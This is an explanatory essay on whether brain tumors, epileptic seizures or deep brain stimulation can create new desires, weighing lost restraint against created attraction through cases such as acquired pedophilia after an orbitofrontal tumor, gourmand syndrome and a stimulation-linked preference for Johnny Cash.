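# New desires in adults after brain tumors, epilepsy and deep brain stimulation, and what they suggest about artificial learners

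## Desire, restraint and the brain circuits behind them

Occasionally, an adult develops a desire that is out of character, and doctors find a local change in the brain. Some people with no known history of sexual interest in children have developed it while a tumor grew in the frontal lobe. Others have become intensely religious with epilepsy, or have started to gamble after surgeons implanted a stimulating electrode. It is unclear whether the brain change created a new desire or had another effect that looks the same from outside.

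A desire, or motive, is a state that makes an agent pursue a particular kind of thing across different situations. Someone who looks for the casino in every town, borrows to play and hides the losses almost certainly has a desire to gamble, while someone who places one bet at a wedding party may not. Sustained pursuit depends on several brain processes, and a disease may disturb one of them while leaving the rest largely intact.

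### Wanting, liking and restraint

Experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, have distinguished wanting, the motivational pull of a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives when it arrives. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace the distinction to work on the facial expressions of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones much as human infants do. After a toxin had destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in reward and action, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they still showed normal "liking" reactions when a sweet solution was infused into their mouths, and they could learn to find the same taste disgusting. Stimulating the dopamine system made the animals pursue food more without showing more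 enjoyment of it.

A rat's facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure, but the human evidence supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, yet patients who have grown apathetic about rewards still give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness.

People can also want something without noticing that they want it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users reported that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. This matters for the medical cases because patients' own accounts of what they wanted, and since when, are often most of the evidence.

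Restraint is the capacity to hold back from acting on a desire. Robinson and Berridge distinguish it from wanting. Drugs may weaken self-control by damaging the frontal lobes, but they think the urge itself has a different source. Spencer and Anderton (2024), in *Trait Impulsivity as a Feature of Parkinson's Disease Treatment and Progression*, similarly describe the striatum as promoting impulsive choices and the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus as holding them back. Disinhibition is a general loss of restraint that shows in many kinds of behavior at once. But restraint is probably several abilities, such as stopping a movement already under way, waiting for a larger reward and declining a bad risk, and a treatment can impair one without affecting the others.

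### What the main regions contribute

The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Neurologists long thought it acted as a brake on behavior, partly because patients often became disinhibited after surgeons cut into it, as *Reactive and Proactive Adaptation of Cognitive and Motor Neural Signals* recounts. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes the two dominant recent theories. In one, the region represents how much each option is worth. In the other, it represents what situation the animal is in and what leads to what. The effects of lesions in monkeys are hard to explain with a simple version of the value theory. Monkeys without a working orbitofrontal cortex learn which objects bring food just as well as intact animals do, but after eating their fill of a favorite food, they keep choosing the object that leads to it. They seem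 to keep the value they learned but lose the ability to update it.

There is still evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex also helps restrain behavior. *Optogenetic Inhibition of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Disrupts Inhibitory Control during Stop-Change Performance* reports that switching off excitatory neurons in this region with light made rats worse at inhibitory control. A tumor there could therefore change what a person values or weaken their restraint, and a scan alone will not show which.

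Learning the initial value of a cue or an action appears to depend on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. According to *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit*, simple reward learning survives damage to the orbitofrontal cortex but not to the amygdala.

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, comes closer than other regions to having cells dedicated to particular motives. Stimulating certain groups of its cells evokes inborn behaviors, and silencing the same cells blocks them, as *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* summarizes. *The elusive concept of sexual motivation* reports that when experimenters silenced the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, in male rats, the animals lost their preference for a sexual incentive but approached a social one as before and moved about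 normally. So a local change can remove one kind of desire and spare another. But this result concerns the loss of an inborn motive in rats, and it does not show that damage can add a desire, still less a desire for something the animal had never pursued. Other parts of the hypothalamus help to rank needs against one another. *Balancing acts* describes how its lateral part combines signals about food, safety and company.

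The temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, is closely tied to memory and emotion. In temporal lobe epilepsies, abnormal activity in the lobe and the regions connected to it is enough to disturb emotion, memory and the sense of self. *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy* makes this point at length. These are disturbances of experience, which may or may not amount to new desires.

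The subthalamic nucleus is a small structure deep in the brain and the usual target for electrodes in Parkinson's disease. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) argue in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* that it gives people more time to decide. In the standard model of a decision, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person commits; the nucleus seems to raise that threshold when a choice is hard. In one experiment they review, patients judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right while their electrodes delivered short bursts of current. Patients normally slowed down for difficult clouds. Bursts between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared abolished this extra caution, but bursts at other moments did not. This is restraint only in a narrow sense, because it operates over fractions of a second.

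The motor and emotional parts of the subthalamic nucleus also lie close together. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* links psychiatric side effects to electrodes near the lower inner surface of the nucleus. However, Bertrand, Chabardes and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of the subthalamic nucleus to motor, cognitive and limbic processes*, note that researchers still disagree about how the nucleus is divided.

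### How tumors, seizures and electrodes disturb tissue

Tumors damage the brain in several ways at once, most obviously by pressing on it. In *Mechanical compression induces neuronal apoptosis, reduces synaptic activity, and promotes glial neuroinflammation*, Zarodniuk, Wenninger and colleagues (2026) applied 0.14 kilopascals of pressure to human neurons in a dish. This is about the pressure under 1.4 centimeters of water and close to what an aggressive brain tumor exerts. Within 24 hours, the number of dying cells had more than doubled, the neurons had fewer apparent connections, and the surviving neurons were less active. In a patient, the rigid skull makes this worse because the tissue has no room to move.

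Gliomas, which arise from the brain's supporting cells, also invade the brain by spreading along its nerve fibers, whereas meningiomas grow from the surrounding membranes and mostly push on it. In a study of 29 people with meningiomas, cited by Martínez Lozada, Pozo Neira and Leon-Rojas (2025) in *From Tumor to Network*, the loss of coordinated activity across the brain correlated with the volume of swollen tissue, not the size of the tumor. Tumors can also excite brain activity as well as silence it. Gliomas release large amounts of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger, and *Decoding autophagy in neuro-tumor crosstalk* gives this as one reason many glioma patients have seizures.

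All this usually takes months or years. Slow growth gives the brain time to shift functions elsewhere, and *The impact of etiology in lesion-symptom mapping* points out that a tumor may displace tissue without destroying it. Recovery after surgery therefore varies. Martínez Lozada and colleagues describe connections returning over weeks to months, with some deficits persisting. A 2007 case report, *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor*, describes a much faster recovery in a 16-year-old boy whose conduct had worsened since he was seven. His mother called it "nearly instantaneous", and the worst of the behavior stopped within hours of the operation. His doctors suspected that the tumor had impaired fibers running from the orbitofrontal cortex to the amygdala, releasing behavior that the brain normally suppresses. Dead neurons do not recover within hours, so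 the cause must have been at least partly reversible. The explanation is less certain than the speed of the recovery, because the doctors had seen no neurological sign of pressure before the operation, and the surgeons reached the tumor by cutting through a nearby tract, which is itself a treatment for some psychiatric illnesses.

A seizure is a burst of abnormal, excessive or synchronized activity among neurons. When it begins in one part of the brain, its first stage may be an aura, a feeling or perception that only the patient notices. Picard (2023) reports in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* that an aura usually lasts between a few seconds and half a minute, and never more than two or three minutes. A seizure can start in a region that produces no symptoms, with the first symptom coming from a region it reaches a moment later, so the experience may arise in a different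 place from the seizure.

*Postictal Encephalopathy After Status Epilepticus* describes confusion or psychiatric symptoms that can last minutes, days or even weeks after a seizure. Very long seizures can also kill neurons. Doctors see symptoms between seizures too, which *Neuropsychiatry revisited* separates from those just before, during and after one. A 20-second aura is too short to be a lasting desire, so if a patient's aims change for years, the cause must outlast the discharge: repeated seizures, the underlying disease, or what the patient made of the experience.

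In deep brain stimulation (DBS), electrodes implanted in the brain deliver continuous pulses, commonly 130 or more a second. In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of deep brain stimulation across spatiotemporal resolutions*, Neumann, Steiner and Milosevic (2023) explain that these pulses do more than switch one spot on or off. In the subthalamic nucleus, they quiet the cell bodies near the electrode but also trigger signals that travel in both directions along passing fibers to distant regions. Experts have not agreed on a single mechanism.

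Doctors can adjust or stop deep brain stimulation, unlike a lesion. Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation* that modest changes in timing or pattern can have disproportionate clinical effects. How fast the effect wears off depends on the symptom. In people with cervical dystonia, a disorder of involuntary neck contractions, *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* found that symptoms returned partly at once and fully within two days of switching off the stimulation. Doctors can therefore run something close to an experiment on a single person by turning the current on, off and on again. In Parkinson's disease, however, doctors tend to reduce the dose of dopamine drugs after surgery, which makes the effects of the stimulation harder to separate from those of the lower dose.

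### Four explanations and a toy model

The medical cases have four competing explanations. On the created-desire view, the brain change itself made the person want a kind of thing that had never attracted them before. On the lost-restraint view, the person already had the desire, and the change removed what had kept them from acting on it. On the raised-wanting view, the change strengthened the person's desire for rewards in general, and the rewards that already mattered to them came to dominate their behavior. On the interpreted-experience view, the change produced a strange and powerful experience, and the new desire grew out of the person's attempt to make sense of it.

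A toy model helps to keep them apart. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers. Suppose a person acts when

gain × learned value − restraint

is above zero. Gain is the general strength of wanting, learned value is how much this particular kind of thing has come to matter, and restraint is what the pull has to overcome. With gain 1, value 1 and restraint 2 the sum is −1, and nothing happens. Raise the gain to 3 and it becomes 3 − 2 = 1, so the person acts. Raise the value to 3 instead and the sum is again 1. Cut restraint to 0.5 and it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is also enough. A doctor who sees only the act sees the same thing three times.

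Other options are more informative. The table adds a second temptation the person had also resisted, an ordinary pleasure worth 2.5 that they already pursued, and something worth nothing to them.

| Change | Act in question (value 1) | Second temptation (value 1) | Ordinary pleasure (value 2.5) | Thing of no value (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Gain raised to 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | −2 |
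| Value of the act in question raised to 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Restraint cut to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Changing the value of one option doesn't affect how strongly the person pursues the others. Higher gain and lower restraint both release the second temptation too, so a single new pursuit in an otherwise unchanged life is evidence against both. Telling gain from restraint is harder, because they can release the same options. Raising only the gain, to 4, or lowering only the restraint, to 0.5, would release every option worth more than 0.5. The two changes differ in how hard the person pursues each option. Lower restraint strengthens every pursuit by the same amount, while higher gain strengthens pursuit of the most valued options most. A gain of 3, for example, raises pursuit of the ordinary pleasure from 0.5 to 5.5.

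Herz and colleagues make a similar distinction in Parkinson's disease. Dopamine drugs make patients more sensitive to the possible benefits of a choice and less sensitive to its drawbacks, while stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus makes them decide faster. The two distinctions match only loosely, because a person can decide quickly without choosing the more tempting option.

In real brains, the patterns in the table can be hard to tell apart. Robinson and Berridge hold that heightened wanting may narrow onto drugs through repeated pairing with drug cues, and a gain narrowed in this way would look just like one changed value. Restraint might also fail for only one class of acts. Interpreted experience has no row in the table because it too ends in a changed value. Its history would set it apart, since the experience comes first, followed by reasons that the person can give.

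The column for the thing of no value presents the hardest problem. Zero multiplied by any gain is still zero, and removing all restraint raises the sum only to zero, so a person will start to pursue the thing only if its value to them changes. Such a change would be strong evidence that something had created a new desire. But a person who saw no value in the thing before the illness would have behaved just like one who felt some pull and held back, so a history without the behavior can't show which of the two they were.

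## The view that a local change can create a new desire

The best-known evidence for this view is the case of an American schoolteacher with a brain tumor. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, neurologists at the University of Virginia, published it in 2003 as *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign*. The case is now the standard example of acquired pedophilia, the clinical label for sexual behavior or urges toward children that first appear with a brain disease. The chronology of the case comes mostly from two press accounts that drew on interviews with both doctors: Pinto's *Putting the Brain On Trial* (2003) and CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*.

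### The schoolteacher's tumor

The man was 40 and married, with a young stepdaughter and no known history of offending. According to CBS News, he remembered no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. Pinto writes that he had never before visited child pornography sites or paid for sex. Burns and Swerdlow report that he had had a strong interest in pornography since adolescence, which neither press account mentions, but that he denied any earlier attraction to children.

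In 2000 he began to collect magazines and visit websites, many of them devoted to children and adolescents, and to solicit prostitutes at massage parlors. At first he carefully hid this from his family, according to Shapiro's *The Curious Case of "Mr. Oft"* (2015). He then made sexual advances toward his stepdaughter. After several weeks she told her mother, who reported him. A court convicted him of child molestation, and doctors gave him drugs to suppress his sexual drive. The judge let him attend a 12-step program for sexual addiction instead of going to jail. He badly wanted to stay out of prison, but he kept asking staff and other participants for sex, and the program expelled him.

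The night before his sentencing, he went to the university hospital with a headache. He was thinking about suicide and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. Burns recalled some concern that he was faking illness to avoid court. During the examination he asked nurses and female doctors to go to bed with him, and he did not seem to mind that he had urinated on himself. The Hook's *Pedophile fix*, a longer version of the story that CBS News carried, dates his trouble walking to the day after admission. He also could not write or copy drawings normally. A scan then showed an egg-sized tumor in the right orbitofrontal cortex.

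Surgeons removed the tumor within days, and the urges went away. He completed a treatment program and eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. Seven months after the operation according to Pinto, or about a year after it according to CBS News, the headaches returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumor had partly regrown. Surgeons operated again in 2002, and the behavior stopped.

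### What the sequence establishes

If the tumor had grown only once and surgeons had removed it only once, other things could explain the improvement. Between the offenses and the recovery, the man had lost his home, been tried and faced prison, and any of these might change how someone behaves. *Glioblastoma and new-onset criminal behaviors in a geriatric patient*, a 2025 case report from Switzerland, has this problem. The patient had no record of offending before he developed an aggressive brain tumor. After radiotherapy and chemotherapy he was calm, and his letters were polite and free of threats and sexual content. But by then he was living in a specialized psychiatric ward under pre-trial detention, which could also have calmed him.

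The schoolteacher's case is stronger because his tumor came and went twice and his behavior changed with it each time, as if a doctor had tested an electrode by switching it on and off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over any few months there was a one in five chance that something unrelated to the tumor would start or stop the behavior. One improvement after surgery would then happen by chance one time in five, but an improvement, a relapse and a second improvement, each matching the tumor's removal or return, would happen by chance only one time in 125 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5).

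The odds of a coincidence are higher than that, because the three changes were not independent. After the first operation, the man and his doctors believed that the tumor was responsible, so a returning headache might have led him to expect a relapse, and a second operation gave him a reason to expect to recover. Cases in which the behavior matches the scans are also more likely to be published. If he had gone back to collecting pornography with a clean scan, doctors would probably have treated it as an ordinary relapse and not reported it. Doctors also had to infer that the tumor was present when the behavior began, because the first scan came months later.

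The accounts also differ on what returned during the relapse. Shapiro, writing twelve years later, says the man was collecting child pornography, while Pinto and CBS News mention only pornography. He had been interested in pornography since his teens, so collecting it again does not by itself show that his interest in children had returned. Whether that interest returned is the part of the sequence that matters most for the created-desire view, and it is the least well documented.

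Still, the tumor was almost certainly what Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, call a "difference-maker" for the man's behavior as a whole, meaning that the behavior would not have occurred without it. But this would be equally true if the tumor had only weakened his restraint, because his restraint would have returned after each operation and failed again when the tumor regrew. The on-off-on-off sequence is good evidence that the tumor caused the behavior, but almost no evidence about whether it did so by changing what attracted him, his wanting in general or his restraint.

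### The argument for a new desire

The case for a created desire has to rest on other details, such as the man's age. Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues point out in *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (2021) that attraction to children that has no known neurological cause typically appears in adolescence and stays stable for life. If the schoolteacher's attraction had begun then, he had lived with it for some 25 years without any known trouble, while working with children. Swerdlow emphasized this normal history when he distinguished his patient from other offenders.

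The man's early caution also supports this view. He hid his new collection from his family, and we would not expect someone who had lost restraint in general to hide things well. Scarpazza, Camperio Ciani and Ferracuti (2020), in *Idiopathic vs acquired pedophilic behavior*, cite him among patients who made no attempt to disguise what they did. That fairly describes his behavior in the hospital but not in the first months. He also knew that his actions were wrong. So at the beginning he apparently had a new interest, an intact sense of right and wrong, and enough self-control to keep a secret. The obvious loss of control came later, as the tumor grew, which suggests that the desire came before the disinhibition.

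This is probably the best argument available from the case, but a disease could impair the ability to resist an act without impairing the ability to hide it. The man's interest in children also came with other changes. He started paying for sex in the same year, and later he propositioned adult women and feared that he would rape one. If the tumor had changed only one value, his other temptations would have stayed as they were. To keep the created-desire view, one has to suppose that the tumor gave him a new attraction and also either weakened his restraint or made him want things more strongly. An egg-sized mass could do both, but this explanation is more complicated than weakened restraint alone.

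Burns told CBS News that the tumor might have "released some pre-existing urges", but that "we just don't know". George Thomas, an emeritus professor of philosophy at the same university, told Pinto that the man "had to have the impulse somewhere within him" and that the tumor only made it harder to resist.

Thomas's "had to" depends on the assumption that damage can only take things away. That assumption is unreliable because tumors can excite tissue as well as silence it. Even damage that only removed a function could produce an attraction the person had never felt. Some models of sexual arousal include more than one kind of inhibition. One kind holds back an act when the person is already aroused. Another works earlier, preventing arousal by making an unsuitable person sexually irrelevant. If a tumor disabled only the earlier kind, the man would begin to feel an attraction that he could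 truthfully say he had never felt before.

Whether to call this creating a desire or releasing one is partly a matter of words. If a desire has to drive pursuit, he had no such desire before the tumor, because he didn't have even an urge to pursue. A defender of the lost-restraint view could reply that the basis for the desire was there all along. But the two views still differ on whether he had felt the attraction for years and resisted it, as the simple lost-restraint view holds, or had felt nothing he needed to resist.

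### What nobody measured

To decide between those claims, we would need to know what attracted the man before, during and after the tumor. The only evidence is his own report, and he had strong reasons to deny an earlier attraction. He was facing prison, and afterwards he wanted to go home to a family that included the child he had abused. Admitting an earlier attraction would also have undermined the tumor explanation, which was a comfort to him. Swerdlow told Pinto that his patient was relieved to learn that he was not the "evil" person he had thought he was destined to be.

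He volunteered his fear of raping his landlady before anyone had found a tumor, though saying so on the eve of his sentencing was unlikely to help him. But someone who is frank about a frightening new urge may still hide an old secret. Tenbergen, Wittfoth and colleagues (2015), in *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia*, warn that men already involved with the courts are less likely to describe their fantasies honestly than men who seek help on their own.

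It also matters how common a hidden interest is. Tenbergen and colleagues estimate that about 1% of men have a true sexual preference for children and that up to 5% have related fantasies. In an older anonymous survey of 193 male college students, 21% admitted some sexual interest in children. The survey did not test for a lasting preference, and its sample was small and limited to college students. But if weak interest is anywhere near that common, it would not be an extraordinary coincidence for one man with an orbitofrontal tumor to have had it before the tumor.

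The usual physical test, phallometry, records genital response to images of people at different stages of development. According to Tenbergen and colleagues, it detects 55–61% of men who have the attraction and wrongly flags 4–5% of those who do not. A normal result from before the illness would have been weak evidence that the attraction was absent, because the test misses around four in ten men who have it.

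A series of tests would have been more useful. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 95.5%, and a man takes it before the tumor, while the tumor is growing and after its removal. If he had the attraction all along, the chance of a negative, then a positive, then a negative result is 0.42 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 10%. If the attraction came and went with the tumor, the chance is 0.955 × 0.58 × 0.955, or about 53%. So that pattern would be about five times as likely if the attraction had changed. This assumes that errors on different tests are independent, which is doubtful, since a man who can fool the test once can probably fool it again.

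Some men try to suppress their response, and a tumor that weakened this ability could turn a negative result into a positive one without changing what attracts them. The best objective measure, like the man's behavior, would then fail to distinguish a new desire from lost restraint. Researchers developed an indirect alternative, timing how long someone looks at each picture, partly to get around faking, but a frontal tumor could alter that behavior too.

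### The drugs

The schoolteacher was also taking medicines that can lower sexual drive. Scarpazza and colleagues' 2021 study lists fluoxetine, an antidepressant, and medroxyprogesterone, a hormone treatment that reduces testosterone, along with two drugs for blood pressure and nausea. According to Pinto, doctors started the drugs meant to suppress his sexual drive after his conviction and before he entered the 12-step program. He was therefore probably on medroxyprogesterone when the program expelled him and when he propositioned the nurses. It is less clear when he began taking fluoxetine. Scarpazza and colleagues note only that patients in such cases usually started their drugs after their symptoms appeared.

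This timing partly supports the tumor explanation. Medroxyprogesterone cannot have caused the onset, it had not stopped the behavior by the time he reached the hospital, and he improved after surgery. But hormone treatment takes time to work, so it could have contributed to the months of improvement that followed.

It could also have hidden an attraction that was still there. *Medroxyprogesterone acetate antiandrogen treatment of hypersexuality in a pedophiliac sex offender*, a 1983 case report, describes a man who took the drug for 500 days. His testosterone fell nearly to female levels, his libido decreased and he committed no further offenses, but his sexual orientation did not change. A patient in this state might honestly say his urges had gone.

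Stopping the drug might also explain the relapse. If the schoolteacher stopped taking it after his first operation, his testosterone would have recovered over the following months, at about the time the tumor was regrowing. If he was still taking it when he relapsed, the tumor looks more important. Neither Pinto nor Scarpazza and colleagues report when he stopped, or whether doctors gave it to him again around the second operation.

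### A pediatrician with a tumor at the base of the skull

A second case offers a more specific mechanism. *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex* (Sartori, Scarpazza and Codognotto, 2016) describes a 64-year-old Italian pediatrician. Police arrested him for sexual behavior toward a child in a kindergarten doctor's office, where he had left the door wide open. He had been married for more than 40 years, had two children and had no history of abnormal sexual behavior. Unlike the schoolteacher, he did not seem to grasp how serious his actions were.

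A scan showed a clivus chordoma, a slow-growing tumor that starts in the bone at the base of the skull. It measured 4 by 3 centimeters, pressed on the orbitofrontal cortex, the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves, and had displaced the pituitary gland. The patient had tunnel vision and double vision, cried uncontrollably and did badly on tests of moral reasoning, abstract thinking and recognizing emotions. After surgeons removed the tumor, all these symptoms receded, as did his urges toward children.

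Sartori and colleagues propose that the tumor changed what attracted the patient by pressing on his hypothalamus, and weakened his control over acting on that attraction by pressing on his orbitofrontal cortex. They think neither effect would have been enough alone, because many patients with frontal damage become sexually inappropriate, but usually without any change in the kind of person they pursue. This is the most plausible version of the view that a local change can create a new desire, because it accepts that the patient was disinhibited as well as newly attracted. It also attributes the new attraction to the hypothalamus, where silencing particular cells in rats removes a sexual preference and leaves other motives intact.

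One operation relieved the pressure on both regions, so the recovery would have looked the same if the frontal pressure had caused everything. His history also suggests that he had lost restraint. His wife said that he had become irritable about two years earlier and had then begun doing things like stealing postcards from museum shops. One night he looked at adult pornography without caring whether she caught him. He had been disinhibited in several ways for some time before the arrest, whereas the schoolteacher had kept his interest secret at first.

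Scarpazza, Camperio Ciani and Ferracuti write that this tumor also regrew, that the interest in children returned with it, and that a second operation ended the interest again. If so, there are two cases rather than one in which the behavior appeared, stopped, returned and stopped again along with a tumor. That would make it much harder to attribute the behavior to coincidence rather than to the tumors. The 2016 letter describes only the first operation, possibly because the second had not yet happened. A second cycle would not help separate the role of the hypothalamus from that of the frontal lobe.

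Experts are divided about the hypothalamus too. An international panel drew up the guidelines in *Acquired Pedophilia* in 2023 through repeated rounds of voting. Only 53.9% of the panel agreed that a lesion affecting the hypothalamus can potentially cause acquired pedophilia, but agreement rose to 92.3% when the organizers replaced "cause" with "contribute". For the orbitofrontal cortex, 84.6% accepted "cause" in a statement that gave the region's role in impulse control as the reason. The panel was thus much more willing to call a lesion a cause when the proposed mechanism was a loss of restraint than when it was a change in attraction.

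Scarpazza and colleagues (2021) make a more general argument against hidden urges, but it does not seem to succeed. They collected 19 published cases and found that every patient had wider problems with impulse control. At least nine also had impaired moral judgment or social understanding. They suggest that acquired pedophilia requires both kinds of impairment together, and that this makes the release of a latent urge a less likely explanation, although they say the point needs more work. But a latent urge could just as well emerge only when both self-control and an understanding of the harm fail. The schoolteacher, the most famous of the 19, is also one of the four patients whose moral judgment they list as spared.

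The rarity of such cases is also a problem for the created-desire view. Patrick Kelly, who chaired neurosurgery at New York University, told CBS News that tumors had made his patients hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but that he had never seen one turn someone into a pedophile. If pressure on a particular patch of tissue were enough to create the attraction, surgeons ought to see it more often. Either the damage has to be unusually precise, or something about the patient must also contribute. The lost-restraint view would predict the second possibility, although a patient could have a prior susceptibility without having a prior desire.

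### New tastes with nothing to hide

Much of the doubt in these cases arises because the desire is criminal and shameful. People have far less reason to lie about a new taste in food or music, so harmless cases are a useful check.

Marianne Regard and Theodor Landis reported the largest group in 1997 and called the condition "gourmand syndrome". Among 723 patients with a known or suspected single brain lesion, they found 36 who had become preoccupied with food and developed a preference for fine eating. In 34 of the 36, the lesion was in the front part of the right hemisphere. One patient was a political journalist who had shown no special interest in food before his stroke. In the hospital he began filling his diary with thoughts of meals, and after he recovered he became a food columnist.

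The journalist had no obvious reason to hide a love of good restaurants for decades, and it is unclear what restraint the stroke could have removed. The patients wanted good food and not just more of it, so a general increase in appetite doesn't explain the change either. The syndrome also fits the definition of a desire better than most of the behavior in the tumor cases, because changing careers to write about food involves planning and years of pursuit across many situations.

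But everyone already wants food, so a lesion that turned an ordinary eater into a gourmet changed the strength or direction of an existing desire rather than creating one from nothing. Plenty of people also take up cooking or fine dining in middle age, some of them because they decided to enjoy themselves after a serious illness. The 36 patients were only 5% of the group, and without a matched group of people who had no lesion, it is difficult to know how many to expect. The location of the lesions is better evidence, because a decision to enjoy life after a serious illness should be about as common after damage to the left side as to the right.

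Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described an even more specific change in 2014, in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens*. Their patient, a 59-year-old Dutchman, had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower striatum important for reward. Music had never mattered much to him, and for decades he had kept to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and songs in Dutch. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought Cash's CDs and DVDs and stopped listening to anything else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, or someone switched it off by accident, he went back to his old favorites, apparently without deciding to.

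This case shows the same on-off pattern, but stimulation can start and stop within a day, and the man faced no criminal charge and had nothing to gain from inventing a love of country music. Stimulation can have general effects, including mania and gambling, but a general rise in wanting does not easily explain this change, because it should have strengthened his existing favorites most, and he dropped them. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a change in the value of one thing while the rest of the person's life stays the same.

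The evidence still comes from a single patient, and the switching was accidental. Nobody played him songs with the current secretly on or off and recorded what he chose. The main alternative explanation is that the stimulation changed his mood, and the new taste followed from the mood. The stimulation had relieved a lifelong illness and made him more confident, and he said that the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. The music may have suited the way he now felt. When the current stopped, his confidence would fade, and the songs might lose their appeal.

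Either way, the singer was Johnny Cash because of what the radio was playing, not because of where the electrode was. The case therefore supports a weaker claim than the one people usually draw from the schoolteacher. It suggests that a local change can leave someone unusually ready to form a strong new attachment, and that circumstances then determine what the attachment is to. For the schoolteacher, this would mean that he had no hidden attraction to children and that the tumor alone did not determine that he would develop one. He had a long-standing interest in pornography and began spending more time on pornographic websites while the tumor was growing, so he could have become attracted to material he would once have passed over. Neither Thomas's objection nor the man's clean history rules this out, but it remains a guess because the press accounts give no detail about how he first came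 across the material.

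## The view that damage removes restraint from desires already there

Doctors often say that a brain disease "released" a desire, which can mean several things. Take a patient who shows sexual interest in children after the disease begins. The hidden-interest claim is that he had long been attracted to children in particular and had resisted it until the disease struck. The general-disinhibition claim is that he can no longer restrain most of his impulses, so sexual offenses appear alongside theft, rudeness and overeating. The raised-drive claim is that his sexual drive became stronger and less selective, so he began to respond to people who would not have aroused him before.

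Only the hidden-interest claim requires a strong pre-existing desire. General disinhibition requires at least a weak one, because in the toy model losing restraint cannot release something that has no value. If the drive itself increased, restraint may not have changed.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same patient. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* (Mendez, Chow and colleagues, 2000) describes a 60-year-old former professor with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that wastes the frontal and temporal lobes, and a 67-year-old artist with scarring in both temporal lobes. Both had recently become more interested in sex in general. The professor denied any sexual interest in children, and the artist denied any sexual intent toward the boy he had been jailed for molesting. But in long interviews, relatives said that the professor had abused his son about 35 years earlier,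 and the artist's son said that his father had abused him 30 years earlier. Mendez and colleagues concluded that the rise in sexual drive had probably unmasked an old sexual interest in children, and that failing restraint was a less likely cause.

### Joyal's review of 64 cases

Christian Joyal, a psychologist in Quebec, made the most thorough attempt to test these claims against the published cases. For *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (2023), he searched five databases up to June 2021, included reports in English, French and German, and excluded cases without evidence of brain damage. He found 64 cases in 29 publications. Only one patient was a woman, and the behavior began at an average age of 52.8 (standard deviation 15.6 years).

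Most of the patients had also acted impulsively in other ways, both sexual and nonsexual. Some shoplifted, hoarded or became aggressive, and one went bankrupt. Joyal concluded that the cases reflect disinhibition and heightened sexuality, and that brain damage had not truly changed what attracted these patients.

The evidence for general disinhibition is good but uneven. Joyal acknowledges that several reports do not mention nonsexual behavior. Some patients do not fit the pattern. A 59-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual after surgeons destroyed part of his right pallidum, a deep brain structure involved in movement. His attention and planning were excellent, and his impulsiveness seemed limited to sex. *Hypersexuality After Right Pallidotomy for Parkinson's Disease* describes a patient, possibly the same man, who had no elevated mood or other signs of mania.

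Joyal's figures support the hidden-interest claim less well. The reports record whether the patient had an earlier interest in children for only 26 of the 64 cases. Doctors found no earlier interest in 21 of those 26 (81%) and found one in the other five. The review is therefore compatible with an earlier interest in as few as 5 of the 64 patients (8%), if none of the 38 undocumented patients had one, or as many as 43 (67%), if all of them did.

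A 1947 report accounts for 24 of the 38 gaps. It describes men with lasting brain damage from encephalitis lethargica, an inflammation of the brain. Doctors at the time may not have asked about earlier attractions. Without that report, the range narrows to 53–88%.

One of the five patients with an earlier interest probably does not belong in the review. *A Temporal Link Between Epileptiform Brain Activity, Schizotypy, and Pedophilia* (Poeppl, Peytard and Langguth, 2015) describes the 45-year-old man's pedophilia as lifelong. He said he had never assaulted a child. His brain scan was normal, but a recording of his brain's electrical activity showed epilepsy-like discharges. Leaving him out slightly raises the share of patients without an earlier interest, to 84%.

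On the other hand, three patients whom Joyal's table lists as having had no earlier interest may have had one. Two come from a study of brain-injured offenders that his own introduction cites as an exception because there was an earlier interest. The third is the Virginia schoolteacher. In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) think his tumor probably made an existing interest worse. Reclassifying all three would lower the share with no earlier interest to about 70%.

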